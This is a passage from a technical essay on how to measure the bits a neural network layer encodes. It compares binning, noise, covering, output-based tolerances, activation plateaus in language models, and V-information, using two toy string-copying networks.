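Running out of digits also limits which functions other than copying a network can represent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, by Hwang, Park and colleagues, starts from the observation that a network with rounded arithmetic can represent every function of its inputs only if it keeps different inputs distinct.

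Storage is again a poor measure of how much a hidden layer encodes. In float32, A's hidden layer takes up 640 bits and B's takes up 32, but both hold the same 20-bit string.

### Changing the bin width

Binning gives very different results for the two networks. If the bins start at 0 and are at most 1 wide, A's zeros and ones fall in different bins. Each string therefore has its own combination of bins, and the binned entropy is 20 bits.

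In B, bins of width 0.001 divide the range into 1,000 nearly equally likely intervals, which gives log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. At a width of 0.00001 there are 100,000 intervals, or 16.6 bits. At 0.0000001 the bins are narrower than the spacing between activations, so each string has its own bin.

| Bin width | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.001 | 20 bits | 10 bits |
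| 0.00001 | 20 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 0.0000001 | 20 bits | 20 bits |

A's size is stable over a huge range of bin widths, as we would hope for a meaningful number. B's size grows by 3.3 bits with every tenfold reduction in width, as a continuous variable's would, until the bins reach the actual spacing of B's values. The first three widths alone would show no sign of a limit at 20 bits.

Adding noise gives similar results. If every unit has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, A still carries almost exactly 20 bits, because noise this weak practically never turns a 0 into a 1. B's activation has a variance of 1/12, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 8.3 and, by the formula for a noisy unit, it can carry at most ½ log₂ 9.3 ≈ 1.6 bits. To carry 20 bits, B would need a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion.

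The lower figures for B are correct when something disturbs h. A disturbance of a thousandth, for example, destroys the later bits, and B stops copying correctly. The same disturbance wouldn't affect A if its outputs were rounded to the nearest whole number. But if nothing disturbs h, B's output depends on all 20 bits, and a size of 10 bits can't explain how B copies the other half of the string.

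### A tolerance on the average difference

A is harder to handle than it has looked so far if we measure the distance between two activation vectors by their average absolute difference, as the SERI MATS team did for its five-bit strings. When two strings differ in one bit, one of A's 20 units changes by 1, so the average difference is 1/20 = 0.05. At a tolerance of 0.1, strings that differ in at most two bits therefore count as the same, even though A must produce different outputs for them. The number of positions in which two strings differ is called their Hamming distance.

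Merging all strings connected by a chain of steps within the tolerance gives 0 bits. Flipping one bit at a time can turn any string into any other, and each flip is within the tolerance, so all the strings end up in one group.

For the covering number, we need to know how many strings fit in one ball. A ball centred on a string contains the string itself, 20 strings that differ from it in one bit, and 20 × 19/2 = 190 that differ in two. This makes 211 in total, so covering all the strings takes at least

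2²⁰/211 ≈ 4,970 balls, or 12.3 bits.

Moving the centres to points between strings doesn't help. Any two strings in the same ball differ in at most four bits, and a theorem of Daniel Kleitman implies that no set of 20-bit strings with this property has more than 211 members.

The Hamming code, an error-correcting code, gives an upper limit. Its 15-bit version has 2¹¹ codewords, and every 15-bit string differs from some codeword in at most one position, so 11 bits can describe the first 15 with at most one error. At least two of the next three bits must agree, so one bit recording their majority value gives at most one more error. We keep the last two bits unchanged. This takes 11 + 1 + 2 = 14 bits, with at most two errors, so the ε-entropy lies between 12.3 and 14 bits.

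The packing number is the size of the largest set of strings in which any two differ in at least three positions. A longer Hamming code, shortened to 20 positions, provides a set with this spacing. Each position's label is its number, from 1 to 20, written as five binary digits. A string is in the set exactly when the labels of the positions where it has a 1 add up to 00000, adding without carrying so that 1 + 1 = 0 in each column.

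Any two strings in this set differ in at least three positions. Flipping one bit changes the total by that bit's label, which is never zero, and flipping two bits changes it by two different labels, which never cancel. There are 32 possible totals, each produced by the same number of strings, so the set contains 2²⁰/32 = 2¹⁵ strings. The packing number is therefore at least 32,768, or 15 bits.

It can't be much larger. If any two chosen strings differ in at least three positions, no string is within one bit of both. Each chosen string therefore belongs to a separate group of 21, made up of itself and the 20 strings that differ from it in one bit. The 2²⁰ possible strings can contain at most 2²⁰/21 ≈ 49,932 such groups, which corresponds to about 15.6 bits.

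The rate–distortion function, which limits only the error averaged over all strings, gives a smaller size still. With a fair coin's worth of uncertainty in each bit and an average error of 0.1, it is

20 × (1 − h₂(0.1)) = 20 × (1 − 0.469) ≈ 10.6 bits.

Here 0.469 is the uncertainty left in each bit when its stand-in is wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule applied to A | Tolerance or average error | Size |
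|---|---|---|
| Merging chains | 0.1 | 0 bits |
| Rate–distortion function | 0.1 | 10.6 bits |
| Covering | 0.1 | 12.3 to 14 bits |
| Packing | 0.1 | 15 to 15.6 bits |
| Binning each unit | Bin width 0.1 | 20 bits |

Only binning gives the expected answer, because it considers each unit separately. The maximum distance also considers each unit separately, and at a tolerance of 0.1 it gives 20 bits by covering, packing or merging chains. With the average distance, these three methods would give 20 bits if the tolerance were below 0.025. For a thousand-bit network of the same design, the tolerance would have to be below 0.0005.

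B scores lower by the average distance. It has only one unit, so the average difference is just the difference in h, and five balls of radius 0.1 cover all its activations. Its size is 2.3 bits by covering and 3.3 bits by packing. The two networks compute the same function, but at the same tolerance their packing sizes are more than 15 bits and about 3 bits.

### Changing the scale

If we multiply B's hidden activation by 1,000 and divide the weights that lead out of the hidden unit by 1,000, every later unit receives the same input as before, so the network's function is unchanged. However, h now runs from 0 to 1,000, and bins of width 0.1 divide this range into 10,000 intervals instead of 10. The size rises from 3.3 to 13.3 bits, an increase of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

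With bins of width 0.001, the size rises from 10 to 19.9 bits, just under its maximum of 20. Dividing h by 1,000 puts every string in the first of these bins, so the size drops to 0. Similarly, if A's activations shrink to 0 and 0.001, bins of width 0.1 give a size of 0 bits for A.

Scaling up h can even make B look as robust as A. If h is multiplied by 2²⁰, its possible values are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, and any tolerance below 0.5 gives 20 bits. The decoder then needs no large gain, but only because the weights into the hidden unit are now as large as 524,288. The range of possible activations is still about a million times the spacing between them.

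The obvious remedy is to normalise the activations by dividing them by some measure of their spread before applying the tolerance. Dividing each unit's activations by their range (the largest minus the smallest) undoes the scaling, so B has the same size whether or not we multiplied h by 1,000. Dividing by the standard deviation also works, but gives a different size. B's range is 3.46 standard deviations, so bins a thousandth of a standard deviation wide give 11.8 bits, while bins a thousandth of the range wide give 10.

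Normalising doesn't make A and B agree, because no change of scale alters the spacing of activations relative to their range. A's two activations are a full range apart, while B's neighbouring activations are only about a millionth of the range apart.

One unusual input can also distort the normalisation. Suppose a special signal, which isn't one of the strings, sends B's activation to 1,000. B copies strings as well as before, but dividing by the new range squeezes them all into the first thousandth of the normalised range. Bins of width 0.001 then give the strings 0 bits instead of 10. If we divide by the standard deviation instead, the effect depends on how often the signal occurs. If it occurs once in a million inputs, the standard deviation rises from 0.29 to 1.04, which reduces the size of B by almost 2 bits. One could ignore the most extreme activations, but they may be important.

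Activations that don't affect the output cause a different problem. Suppose we add a unit to A with an outgoing weight of zero, and its activation varies evenly between 0 and 0.000001 with something unrelated to the string, such as the brightness of a background. With bins of width 0.1, this unit's activation always falls in the same bin, so the total is 20 bits. If we first divide every unit's activation by its range, the same bins give 23.3 bits, because the tiny variation is now as large as the difference between 0 and 1. A hundred such units, each responding to something different, would add 332 bits.

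We could instead divide the whole layer by one number, such as the largest range of any unit, so that tiny variations stay tiny. But if the unused unit varies between 0 and 1,000, dividing by 1,000 leaves the 20 useful units with activations of 0 and 0.001. With bins of width 0.1, the layer then has a size of 3.3 bits, none of which are about the string.

Mixing units together, like scaling them one at a time, can leave the function the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that any reversible linear transformation of a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, can be undone in the weights that follow. A's activations can be mixed in a similar way. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are its first two activations, and the second unit now outputs a₁ + 0.001a₂. The next layer can recover a₂ by subtracting a₁ and multiplying by 1,000. Both units still have a range of about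 1, so normalising them separately changes almost nothing. But bins of width 0.01 no longer distinguish the second bit's two values, so A's size falls to 19 bits.

One could undo such mixing by finding the directions in which the activation vectors vary and rescaling each to have the same spread. This would recover a₂, but it would also magnify every small variation that the network doesn't use. One cannot tell from the activations alone whether the next layer multiplies a small difference by 1,000 or ignores it.

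### Changing the strings

The 20-bit figure also depends on how often each string occurs. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 10%, independently of the others. Each bit has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the whole string has 9.4 bits. A's binned entropy falls to 9.4 bits, although the network hasn't changed and can still copy every string. Covering and packing numbers stay the same because all the strings remain possible.

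For these strings, the rate–distortion function for A is 0 at an average error of 0.1, because a stand-in of all zeros is wrong in 10% of positions, which is just within the permitted error. By this definition, the layer of a perfect copier would encode nothing.

The number of bits measured in B also depends on which bits of the string are random. If the first ten are always 0 and the last ten are random, A has 10 bits, but bins of width 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00098) give B 0 bits because all its activations fall in the same bin. If the first ten are random and the last ten are always 0, bins of the same width give B all 10 bits. Reversing the order in which B packs the string would swap these two results without affecting its ability to copy.

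Suppose instead that a researcher measures the networks on 100 different random strings, which limits the measured size to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A reaches this limit at every bin width in the table. B typically comes close even with bins of width 0.001, because few of the 100 strings share a bin when there are 1,000 bins. From such a small sample, the researcher can't tell that the networks can copy a million strings or that they store them differently.

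A's layer could hold more than 20 bits. Its hidden units copy their inputs, so if each input could take 32 equally spaced values, the layer would hold 20 × 5 = 100 bits.

A network with room for a string also may not store it. Jelassi and colleagues note that a memory of a thousand 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but that a model may not learn to use it that way. They trained transformers and fixed-memory models, most with about 160 million weights, to copy random strings of letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters.

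In another experiment, the researchers trained models on strings of at most 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The fixed-memory models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately beyond the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. Insufficient memory probably did not cause the sudden drop, since the best fixed-memory model could learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters when trained on them.

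### Correct copies and approximate ones

Perfect copying requires A and B to share only one property, a hidden layer with 2²⁰ states that the later layers can distinguish (2ⁿ for strings of length n). These states can have any spacing, as long as the later layers have enough gain and the arithmetic has enough digits. An output-based tolerance would give both networks 20 bits, because exchanging the activation vectors of any two strings changes at least one output from 0 to 1.

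With real images, the copy doesn't have to be perfect, so even the number of separable states isn't fixed. In the 1980s, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser trained a network to reproduce patches of a photograph (*Learning Internal Representations from Gray-Scale Images*). Each patch had 64 pixels of 8 bits, or 512 bits in total, and had to pass through 16 hidden units. To compare the network with standard image compression, the researchers had to assign a number of bits to the hidden layer, but its activations could take any value between −1 and 1.

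They rounded each activation to one of 32 equally spaced values, which takes 5 bits per unit and 80 bits per patch. The reconstructed photograph looked much the same as it did without rounding, and the stripes on one man's shirt were missing in both. With 16 values, or 64 bits per patch, the image was noticeably worse, and the squared error rose from 0.47% to 0.68% of the image's average squared brightness. Using 32 hidden units with 16 values each restored the stripes but took 128 bits per patch.

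## Tolerances set by what the rest of the network does

In all the definitions so far, a person picks the tolerance by looking at the activations, which don't show whether a small difference has a large effect on the next layer or none. The alternative is to count a difference only if it changes what the rest of the network does. There are several ways to make this precise, and each still requires a choice, though usually one easier to justify than a bin width.

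### Differences measured at the output

Suppose that information can reach the output only through one layer, and let g be the function that the later layers compute. An activation vector a then leads to the output g(a), and the output-based distance between two vectors a and b is

D(a, b) = |g(a) − g(b)|.

D(a, b) is the difference between the outputs that the rest of the network produces from activation vectors a and b, by any agreed measure, such as the largest difference in any output unit. An output-based tolerance δ treats a and b as the same when D(a, b) is less than δ. Closeness still isn't transitive, so we also need a rule for counting distinct vectors. We define the size as the base-2 logarithm of a packing number, which is the largest number of the network's activation vectors whose outputs all differ from one another by at least δ.

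This size survives rescaling. Suppose a reversible transformation M replaces every vector a with M(a), and the next layer undoes it. The later layers now compute g(M⁻¹(·)), and

g(M⁻¹(M(a))) = g(a),

so every output-based distance stays the same. M can multiply all activations by 1,000, scale each unit differently, or mix two units into a₁ + 0.001a₂. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds nothing to the size, however widely its activation varies. Normalising the activations could not deal with all of these cases.

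The two networks that copy 20-bit strings now have the same size, even though A uses one hidden unit per bit and B packs the whole string into one number h. That size is 20 bits at every threshold up to 1, or n bits for strings of length n, because different strings always differ in at least one output bit.

The definition measures what the later layers use, so it can't show where in the network unused information disappears. Since D depends only on the outputs, every layer that all the information passes through has the same size. In the small two-input network, the hidden layer and the output both have a size of 1 bit, although the hidden layer distinguishes all four inputs.

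It also hides how fragile B is. A layer's noise margin is the largest disturbance to its activations that still leaves every output correct after rounding to 0 or 1. In A, each unit can move by almost 0.5. In B, neighbouring values of h are 2⁻²⁰ apart, so no decoder can tolerate a disturbance of half that distance, about 0.0000005. A report of 20 bits for both networks should include these margins, preferably as fractions of each unit's range, so that multiplying h by 1,000 doesn't change them.

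For example, if h can shift by 1% of its range in either direction, only about 50 of its values can be reliably told apart, which is about 5.6 bits.

We still have to choose the threshold δ. The choice hardly matters for copying, where outputs jump from 0 to 1. But if a network's output can be any number between 0 and 1, then 11 outputs fit at a spacing of 0.1 (3.5 bits) and 101 at a spacing of 0.01 (6.7 bits). δ has an advantage over a bin width because people often know what output error they can accept.

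The result also depends on how we measure distance. If we use the average absolute difference between outputs, two 20-bit strings that differ in one position are 0.05 apart. At a threshold of 0.1, the strings we choose must therefore differ from each other in at least two positions. The largest such set has 2¹⁹ strings (for example, all those with an even number of ones), so A and B both drop to 19 bits.

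In a transformer, information can bypass any single activation vector, so the effect of exchanging two vectors depends on the rest of the text. One can define D(a, b) as the largest change in the output from exchanging a and b in any tested context. Testing more contexts can increase the measured size but never reduce it. Suppose two vectors store different door codes, but every test context is a question about the capital of France. Exchanging the vectors doesn't change the output, so they count as the same until someone tests a question about the code.

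### Stable regions in language models

An output-based tolerance is most useful if small differences between activation vectors barely change a trained network's output, and if there are clear boundaries between groups of vectors that give similar outputs. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported early signs of this in GPT-2, an older language model. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for it because, in theory, a network that represents more features than it has dimensions gets some interference between those features. Toy models suggest that such a network needs to correct the resulting errors as it computes.

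Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested models from two families, Qwen2 and OLMo, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They worked with the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads and adds to. They recorded this vector after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, which gave vectors A and B. Then they ran the first prompt again, but replaced its vector with

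A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved.

For dissimilar prompts, the curve had two flat stretches, which the researchers call stable regions, with a sharp jump between them. The model's final vector barely changed while α was small, then switched quickly to near its value for B. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the typical jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. Networks with random weights showed an almost straight line, so training creates the stable regions.

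The smallest Qwen2 model gave nearly straight lines for pairs of similar prompts, such as two that differ only in whether a dusty book gives off a cloud of "mist" or "dust". Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. The evidence for this is weaker because they divided each curve by its own final value, so a large but gradual change would also give a straight line. Similar and dissimilar pairs also behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models.

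These experiments measure "output" as a distance between final activation vectors, which has the usual problems with scale. For three pairs of prompts, the researchers also checked the scores of the two competing next tokens and saw the same kind of jump. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends only on the model's predictions. With base-2 logarithms, this is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from one prediction with a code designed for another. It doesn't depend on the scale of any activation, but it isn't symmetric, so a can be close to b when b isn't close to a.

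A model's tolerance also depends on how many layers are left. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded the result after each later layer. Every layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. Replacing the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with their averages over the interpolation hardly changed the plateaus. Doing the same to the feedforward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, removed the plateaus completely. Correct measurements of tolerance can therefore differ depending on whether they are taken five layers downstream or at the output. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise found that later layers shrink an added vector. The part of the disturbance along the added direction decayed roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

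Plateaus are not balls of equal radius, which makes them harder to convert into a size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activation vectors in six models towards various directions and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network passed a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the most responsive direction had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive one. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it almost immediately. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the largest response that both could reach.

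The shape of the boundary is also informative. Let x and y be the sizes of a disturbance along two directions, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau on its own. The measured boundaries fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

well. With p = 2 this is a circle, and a linear change of coordinates would turn the original boundary into it. Distance-based definitions would then work after suitable rescaling and mixing of the units. For directions chosen to match a concept, such as gender or a programming language, the median of p was about 2.3. For random directions it was about 2.0.

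The difference from a circle is small. At p = 2.3, a disturbance split evenly between two concept directions has to be only about 5% larger than one along a single direction to break the plateau. If the same formula holds for mixtures of 100 directions, the disturbance has to be 35% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction that protects features and suppresses mixtures, but they note that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness that models learn in training. Under either explanation, no linear rescaling makes the tolerance the same in every direction, and this result matters more than the explanation for measuring size. Janiak and colleagues had noted Gemma as an exception to their findings, but the later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B as well.

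The tolerance also depends on which vectors one tests. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activation vectors from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Even when the artificial vectors matched several statistical properties of real ones, they had no plateaus around them.

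Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar contrast in newer models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They took a circle of vectors passing through the directions of two activations and sent it through several layers. The layers shrink differences where the points bunch together and magnify them where the points spread out. Pairs of activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where differences grew, while pairs of artificial vectors with matching averages and variances had none. The height of the barrier distinguished the two kinds of pairs almost perfectly in every model. So anyone who estimates a layer's size by replacing its activations with a bell-shaped distribution may be counting vectors that the later layers process quite differently from real ones.

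Finlayson and colleagues tested whether these basins affect behaviour by pushing activations from English text towards Chinese. When they pushed each activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, the model's top-ranked token was Chinese 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best fixed push. On text from a different source, the figures were 77.9% and 74.8%. These modest gains suggest that the basins affect the output.

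None of these studies counted the regions. Janiak and colleagues list their number and size as open questions, and interpolating between pairs of prompts shows only that boundaries exist. If the English, Greek and Chinese basins that Finlayson and colleagues mapped were the only ones, identifying an activation's basin would take 1.6 bits, but the model obviously keeps more information than the language of the text.

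### Noise in the weights

Disturbing the weights is another way to let the network set its own tolerance. Achille and colleagues, who measured the information in the weights by how much one can disturb them, use the same disturbance to define effective information in the activations. They choose the weight noise to minimise

expected loss + β × information in the weights.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a prior, a distribution fixed before training. It falls as the noise grows, because less precise weights take less information to describe. The number β sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a given reduction in this term. The effective information is the mutual information between the input and the activations of the noisy network. The noise must be unknown to the observer, because a network with one known set of disturbed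 weights is deterministic again.

A single weight shows how this works. Suppose a hidden unit has the activation wx and the output is vwx, the loss is half the mean squared error, and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. The curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as w moves away from its best value, is v² times the average of x². If λ is the standard deviation of the prior, minimising the sum gives the noise a variance of

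β / (curvature + β/λ²).

When λ is large, the noise shifts the output by about √β on average, whatever v is. Doubling w and halving v quarters the curvature and so doubles the noise in the activation, leaving the effective information unchanged. The method therefore adapts to the scale of the activations, as an output-based tolerance does. It also treats unused units sensibly: when v = 0, the curvature is zero and the noise is as large as the prior allows.

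However, the tolerance still depends on a choice, now of β and λ. For ordinary values of λ, the adaptation is also only approximate, because the prior doesn't rescale with the weights. And nobody adds this noise when running the network. Effective information is better read as a measure of how precise the activations need to be than as a count of what they distinguish.

The curvature of the loss links the weights to the activations in another way. Researchers call a trained network's loss minimum flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) shows that flatness limits how strongly a network can react to small changes in its input.

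The idea behind the proof is simple. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. Changing x by a small amount d changes the result by Wd. One can get exactly the same change by leaving x alone and adding

W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

to the weights, because multiplying this by x gives Wd. Every small change to the input therefore has an equivalent change to the weights. If the output hardly reacts to changes in the weights, it can't react much to changes in the input either, unless W is large or x is small. For networks that fit their training data almost exactly under squared error, this gives

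average sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ × √(average of 1/‖x‖²) × √S,

where sensitivity is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, ‖W‖ is the most W can stretch a vector, and S is the sharpness, the sum of the curvatures of the loss.

Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates and batch sizes. Once it fitted the training data, sharpness and sensitivity fell together. They also measured how much the network shrinks a small volume of inputs. In one run this volume kept shrinking after sharpness levelled off, so flatness isn't the only cause of the shrinking. Across 181 vision transformers that others had trained, flatter models were generally less sensitive, with some clear exceptions. The trend appeared only after the researchers normalised both quantities for scale, which makes sense because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's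 can change a ReLU network's sharpness without changing its function.

Chen and colleagues use "compression" to mean low sensitivity, which doesn't measure how many bits a layer encodes. For example, a network that receives slightly noisy 20-bit strings and outputs the clean ones has zero sensitivity to small changes around each string. This is the strongest possible compression in their sense, but the network's layers still have to encode 20 bits. Low sensitivity guarantees only that inputs very close together have similar outputs. It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of distinct outputs.

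### Counting the answers that matter

One can also list the questions that must be answerable from a representation, instead of comparing whole outputs, and find the fewest bits needed to answer them all. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, October 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions, called tasks. An encoder turns an input into a short code before anyone picks a task. A decoder then gets the code and the task and has to answer, with an error rate of at most ε on each task.

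Inputs with the same code form a cell, and the decoder's best answer for a cell is the one that is right for most of its inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that the minimum length of the code is

log₂ K, rounded up,

where K is the fewest cells for which this majority rule has an error rate of at most ε on every task. If the inputs are activation vectors and the tasks are the decisions that later layers make, this is a close relative of an output-based tolerance. Only the answers matter, so rescaling the activations has no effect. The difference is that ε limits how often an answer is wrong, while δ limits how far an output moves.

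For the string-copying networks, each of the 20 output bits is a task. With no errors allowed, the size is 20 bits for both A and B. If each bit may be wrong for 10% of strings, the paper's lower bound is about 10.6 bits. The rate–distortion function gave the same figure for A, but this bound also applies to B.

There may be infinitely many tasks, so the main result limits the length of the code by a measure of how varied the tasks are. The dual VC dimension d* is the largest number of tasks for which every combination of answers occurs for some input. For the copying networks, d* is 20. For a single number and all tasks of the form "is it at most a?", d* is only 1, because a number that is at most 3 is also at most 5, so one of the four combinations never occurs. For any distribution of inputs and any ε up to ¼, a code of at most

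4d* log₂(1/ε) bits

is enough.

The proof builds the code greedily. It starts with no information and adds the answer to a task whenever the answers already included can't predict it with an error rate of at most ε. An answer that is hard to predict must add information, and Hu and colleagues show that each one adds more than 2ε bits of entropy. After t answers, then, the entropy is more than 2εt. But when t is at least d*, at most (et/d*)^d* combinations of answers can occur, where e ≈ 2.718, so

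2εt < d* log₂(et/d*).

The left side grows in proportion to t, while the right side grows only logarithmically, so the process has to stop. The code is the index of the combination that occurred, which is much shorter than the list of answers.

The bound can be loose. For one number spread evenly over its range and an error rate of 1%, it allows 26.6 bits, but 6 bits are enough. They can record which of 50 equal intervals the number falls in. Each interval holds 2% of the values, and a threshold inside an interval gives the wrong answer for at most half of them. But the bound holds for any collection of tasks with the same d*, and for some collections no code can beat it by more than a constant factor.

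Hu and colleagues then tested whether sparse autoencoders, trained only to reconstruct their input, show a similar relation between bits and errors. Each input had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 independent coordinates, each with 1,024 equally likely levels, so an exact description takes 10 bits per coordinate. Each task was to decide whether a given coordinate was at most a given level. After training, they rounded each activation in the autoencoder to between 2 and 32 levels and used the reconstruction to perform the tasks.

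The error on the worst task fell roughly exponentially as the number of bits per coordinate increased, and the trend was similar for all five coordinate counts. Cutting each coordinate's range into 2^m equal intervals also makes the error fall exponentially, with a worst error of 2^−(m+1). With ten coordinates and 32 levels per activation, the code is 68 bits long, compared with 100 bits for an exact description. The 68 bits cover every code the format allows, including codes that the trained autoencoder never produces.

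In another experiment, the inputs were noisy versions of a small number of fixed patterns, including one for each binary string of two to six bits. As the permitted error shrank, the required size levelled off, typically at one to three bits more than the number needed to identify the pattern exactly. A finite set of tasks can therefore have a natural size in bits, as copying does, while the size required for a continuous set keeps growing as the error shrinks. All of these inputs were artificial, so the experiments don't give a size for any language model.

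The paper also gives an example of why reconstruction is a poor substitute for tasks. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the only task is to report the first. A one-bit code that records the second bit is as good for reconstruction as one that records the first, but it is useless for the task. Any definition that treats all variation in the activations as equally important can fail in the same way.

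Applying this definition to a real layer requires a list of tasks, and a language model doesn't come with one. The length of the code also doesn't measure how hard the code is to decode. Hu and colleagues point out that a short code may not allow simple linear readouts, and B's single number is an extreme case.

### Readers with limited abilities

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, account for the difficulty of decoding when they measure information. They start with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, it can contain a lot of information about the sender's plans, because a computer with unlimited power could decrypt it, but someone who can't decrypt it learns practically nothing.

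Their measure, V-information, restricts the reader to a chosen class V of prediction methods. Each reader f in V looks at the activation vector t and assigns a probability f(y | t) to each possible value y of the quantity of interest. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any reader in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | T) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | t).

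H_V(Y) is the same minimum for readers who don't see the activations, and the V-information is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T).

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. V must also allow a reader to ignore the activations, so that the difference is never negative.

Suppose a reader of the two copying networks is restricted to comparing one weighted sum of the activations with one threshold, giving one prediction above it and another below it. In A, the reader can recover any bit by looking at the right unit. In B, it can recover the first bit by checking whether h is at least ½. But the second bit is 0, 1, 0 and 1 in successive quarters of the range, and no single threshold separates the 0s from the 1s. The best threshold is ¼, which gives the correct bit in the lowest quarter and 2-to-1 odds of being right everywhere else. The twentieth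 bit changes at every step of h, so a threshold is almost useless for predicting it.

| Bit of the string | Mutual information, A or B | V-information, A | V-information, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Third | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Twentieth | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.000001 bits |

Adding up the V-information about each of the 20 bits gives 20 for A and about 1.6 for B. Unlike the output-based size, this measure distinguishes the two networks without any noise.

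V-information can increase from one layer to the next, which mutual information with the input can't do in a deterministic network. When B's later layers unpack h into 20 separate units, the V-information for the threshold reader rises from 1.6 bits to 20. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it fits the common view that deep networks gradually make useful information easier to read. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, since one can train a reader from the class and measure how well it predicts. The idea is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as a generalisation of Shannon information that depends on the observer. The paper also describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better without looking.

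If readers can use weights of any size, rescaling or mixing the units makes no difference, because a reader can undo it. However, Xu and colleagues' guarantee for estimating V-information with linear readers assumes a limit on the size of the weights. Under such a limit, shrinking the activations can make the same information unreadable.

The main objection is that the class V is as arbitrary as a bin width. Linear readers are popular because they are easy to train and interpret, but those reasons have little to do with the network. Xu and colleagues reply that it is better to state the assumption openly, which is true but doesn't help anyone choose V.

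A better reply is that the network's later layers already serve as a reader. One could let V consist of those layers with their trained weights, plus the option of ignoring the activations. The V-information about the target output then measures how much the activations help this particular network predict it, and is 20 bits for both A and B. One could also keep the architecture but let the weights vary, which measures what the later layers could learn to extract. Because this class is larger, it may count information that the trained network ignores.

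Choosing the class this way is less arbitrary, but it makes networks harder to compare. B's decoder reads all 20 bits from h, whereas A's single output layer would recover only about 1.6 of them, even with new weights and its outputs rounded to 0 or 1. Within one network, deeper layers also have fewer layers after them, so two layers' sizes can differ partly because their readers differ.

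## How the choice of bins decided a dispute about compression

In 2017, two researchers reported that a deep network discards information about its inputs for most of its training, and argued that this is why it does well on new examples. Other groups repeated the experiment with different activation functions and different ways of measuring information, and several of them saw no such loss. The dispute is the best-documented case of a scientific conclusion depending on the choice of tolerance. The main argument ended in about 2022, although a few groups still make the same kind of measurement.

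### Two phases of training

The claim grew out of a theory called the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues put forward in 1999. It concerns a representation T of an input X from which someone wants to predict a target Y. A good representation keeps information about the target and drops everything else, so it minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how many bits about the input one extra bit about the target is worth. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a deep network approach this ideal during training.

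Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a network whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The hidden units used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The inputs were all 4,096 binary strings of length 12, equally likely, and the network had to give each a yes-or-no label. Symmetries in the labelling rule sorted the strings into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group. At most log₂ 64 = 6 of the 12 bits therefore mattered, and the network could in principle discard the rest.

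They sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins, then calculated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand epochs, they lost information about the input, and the layers nearest the output lost it fastest.

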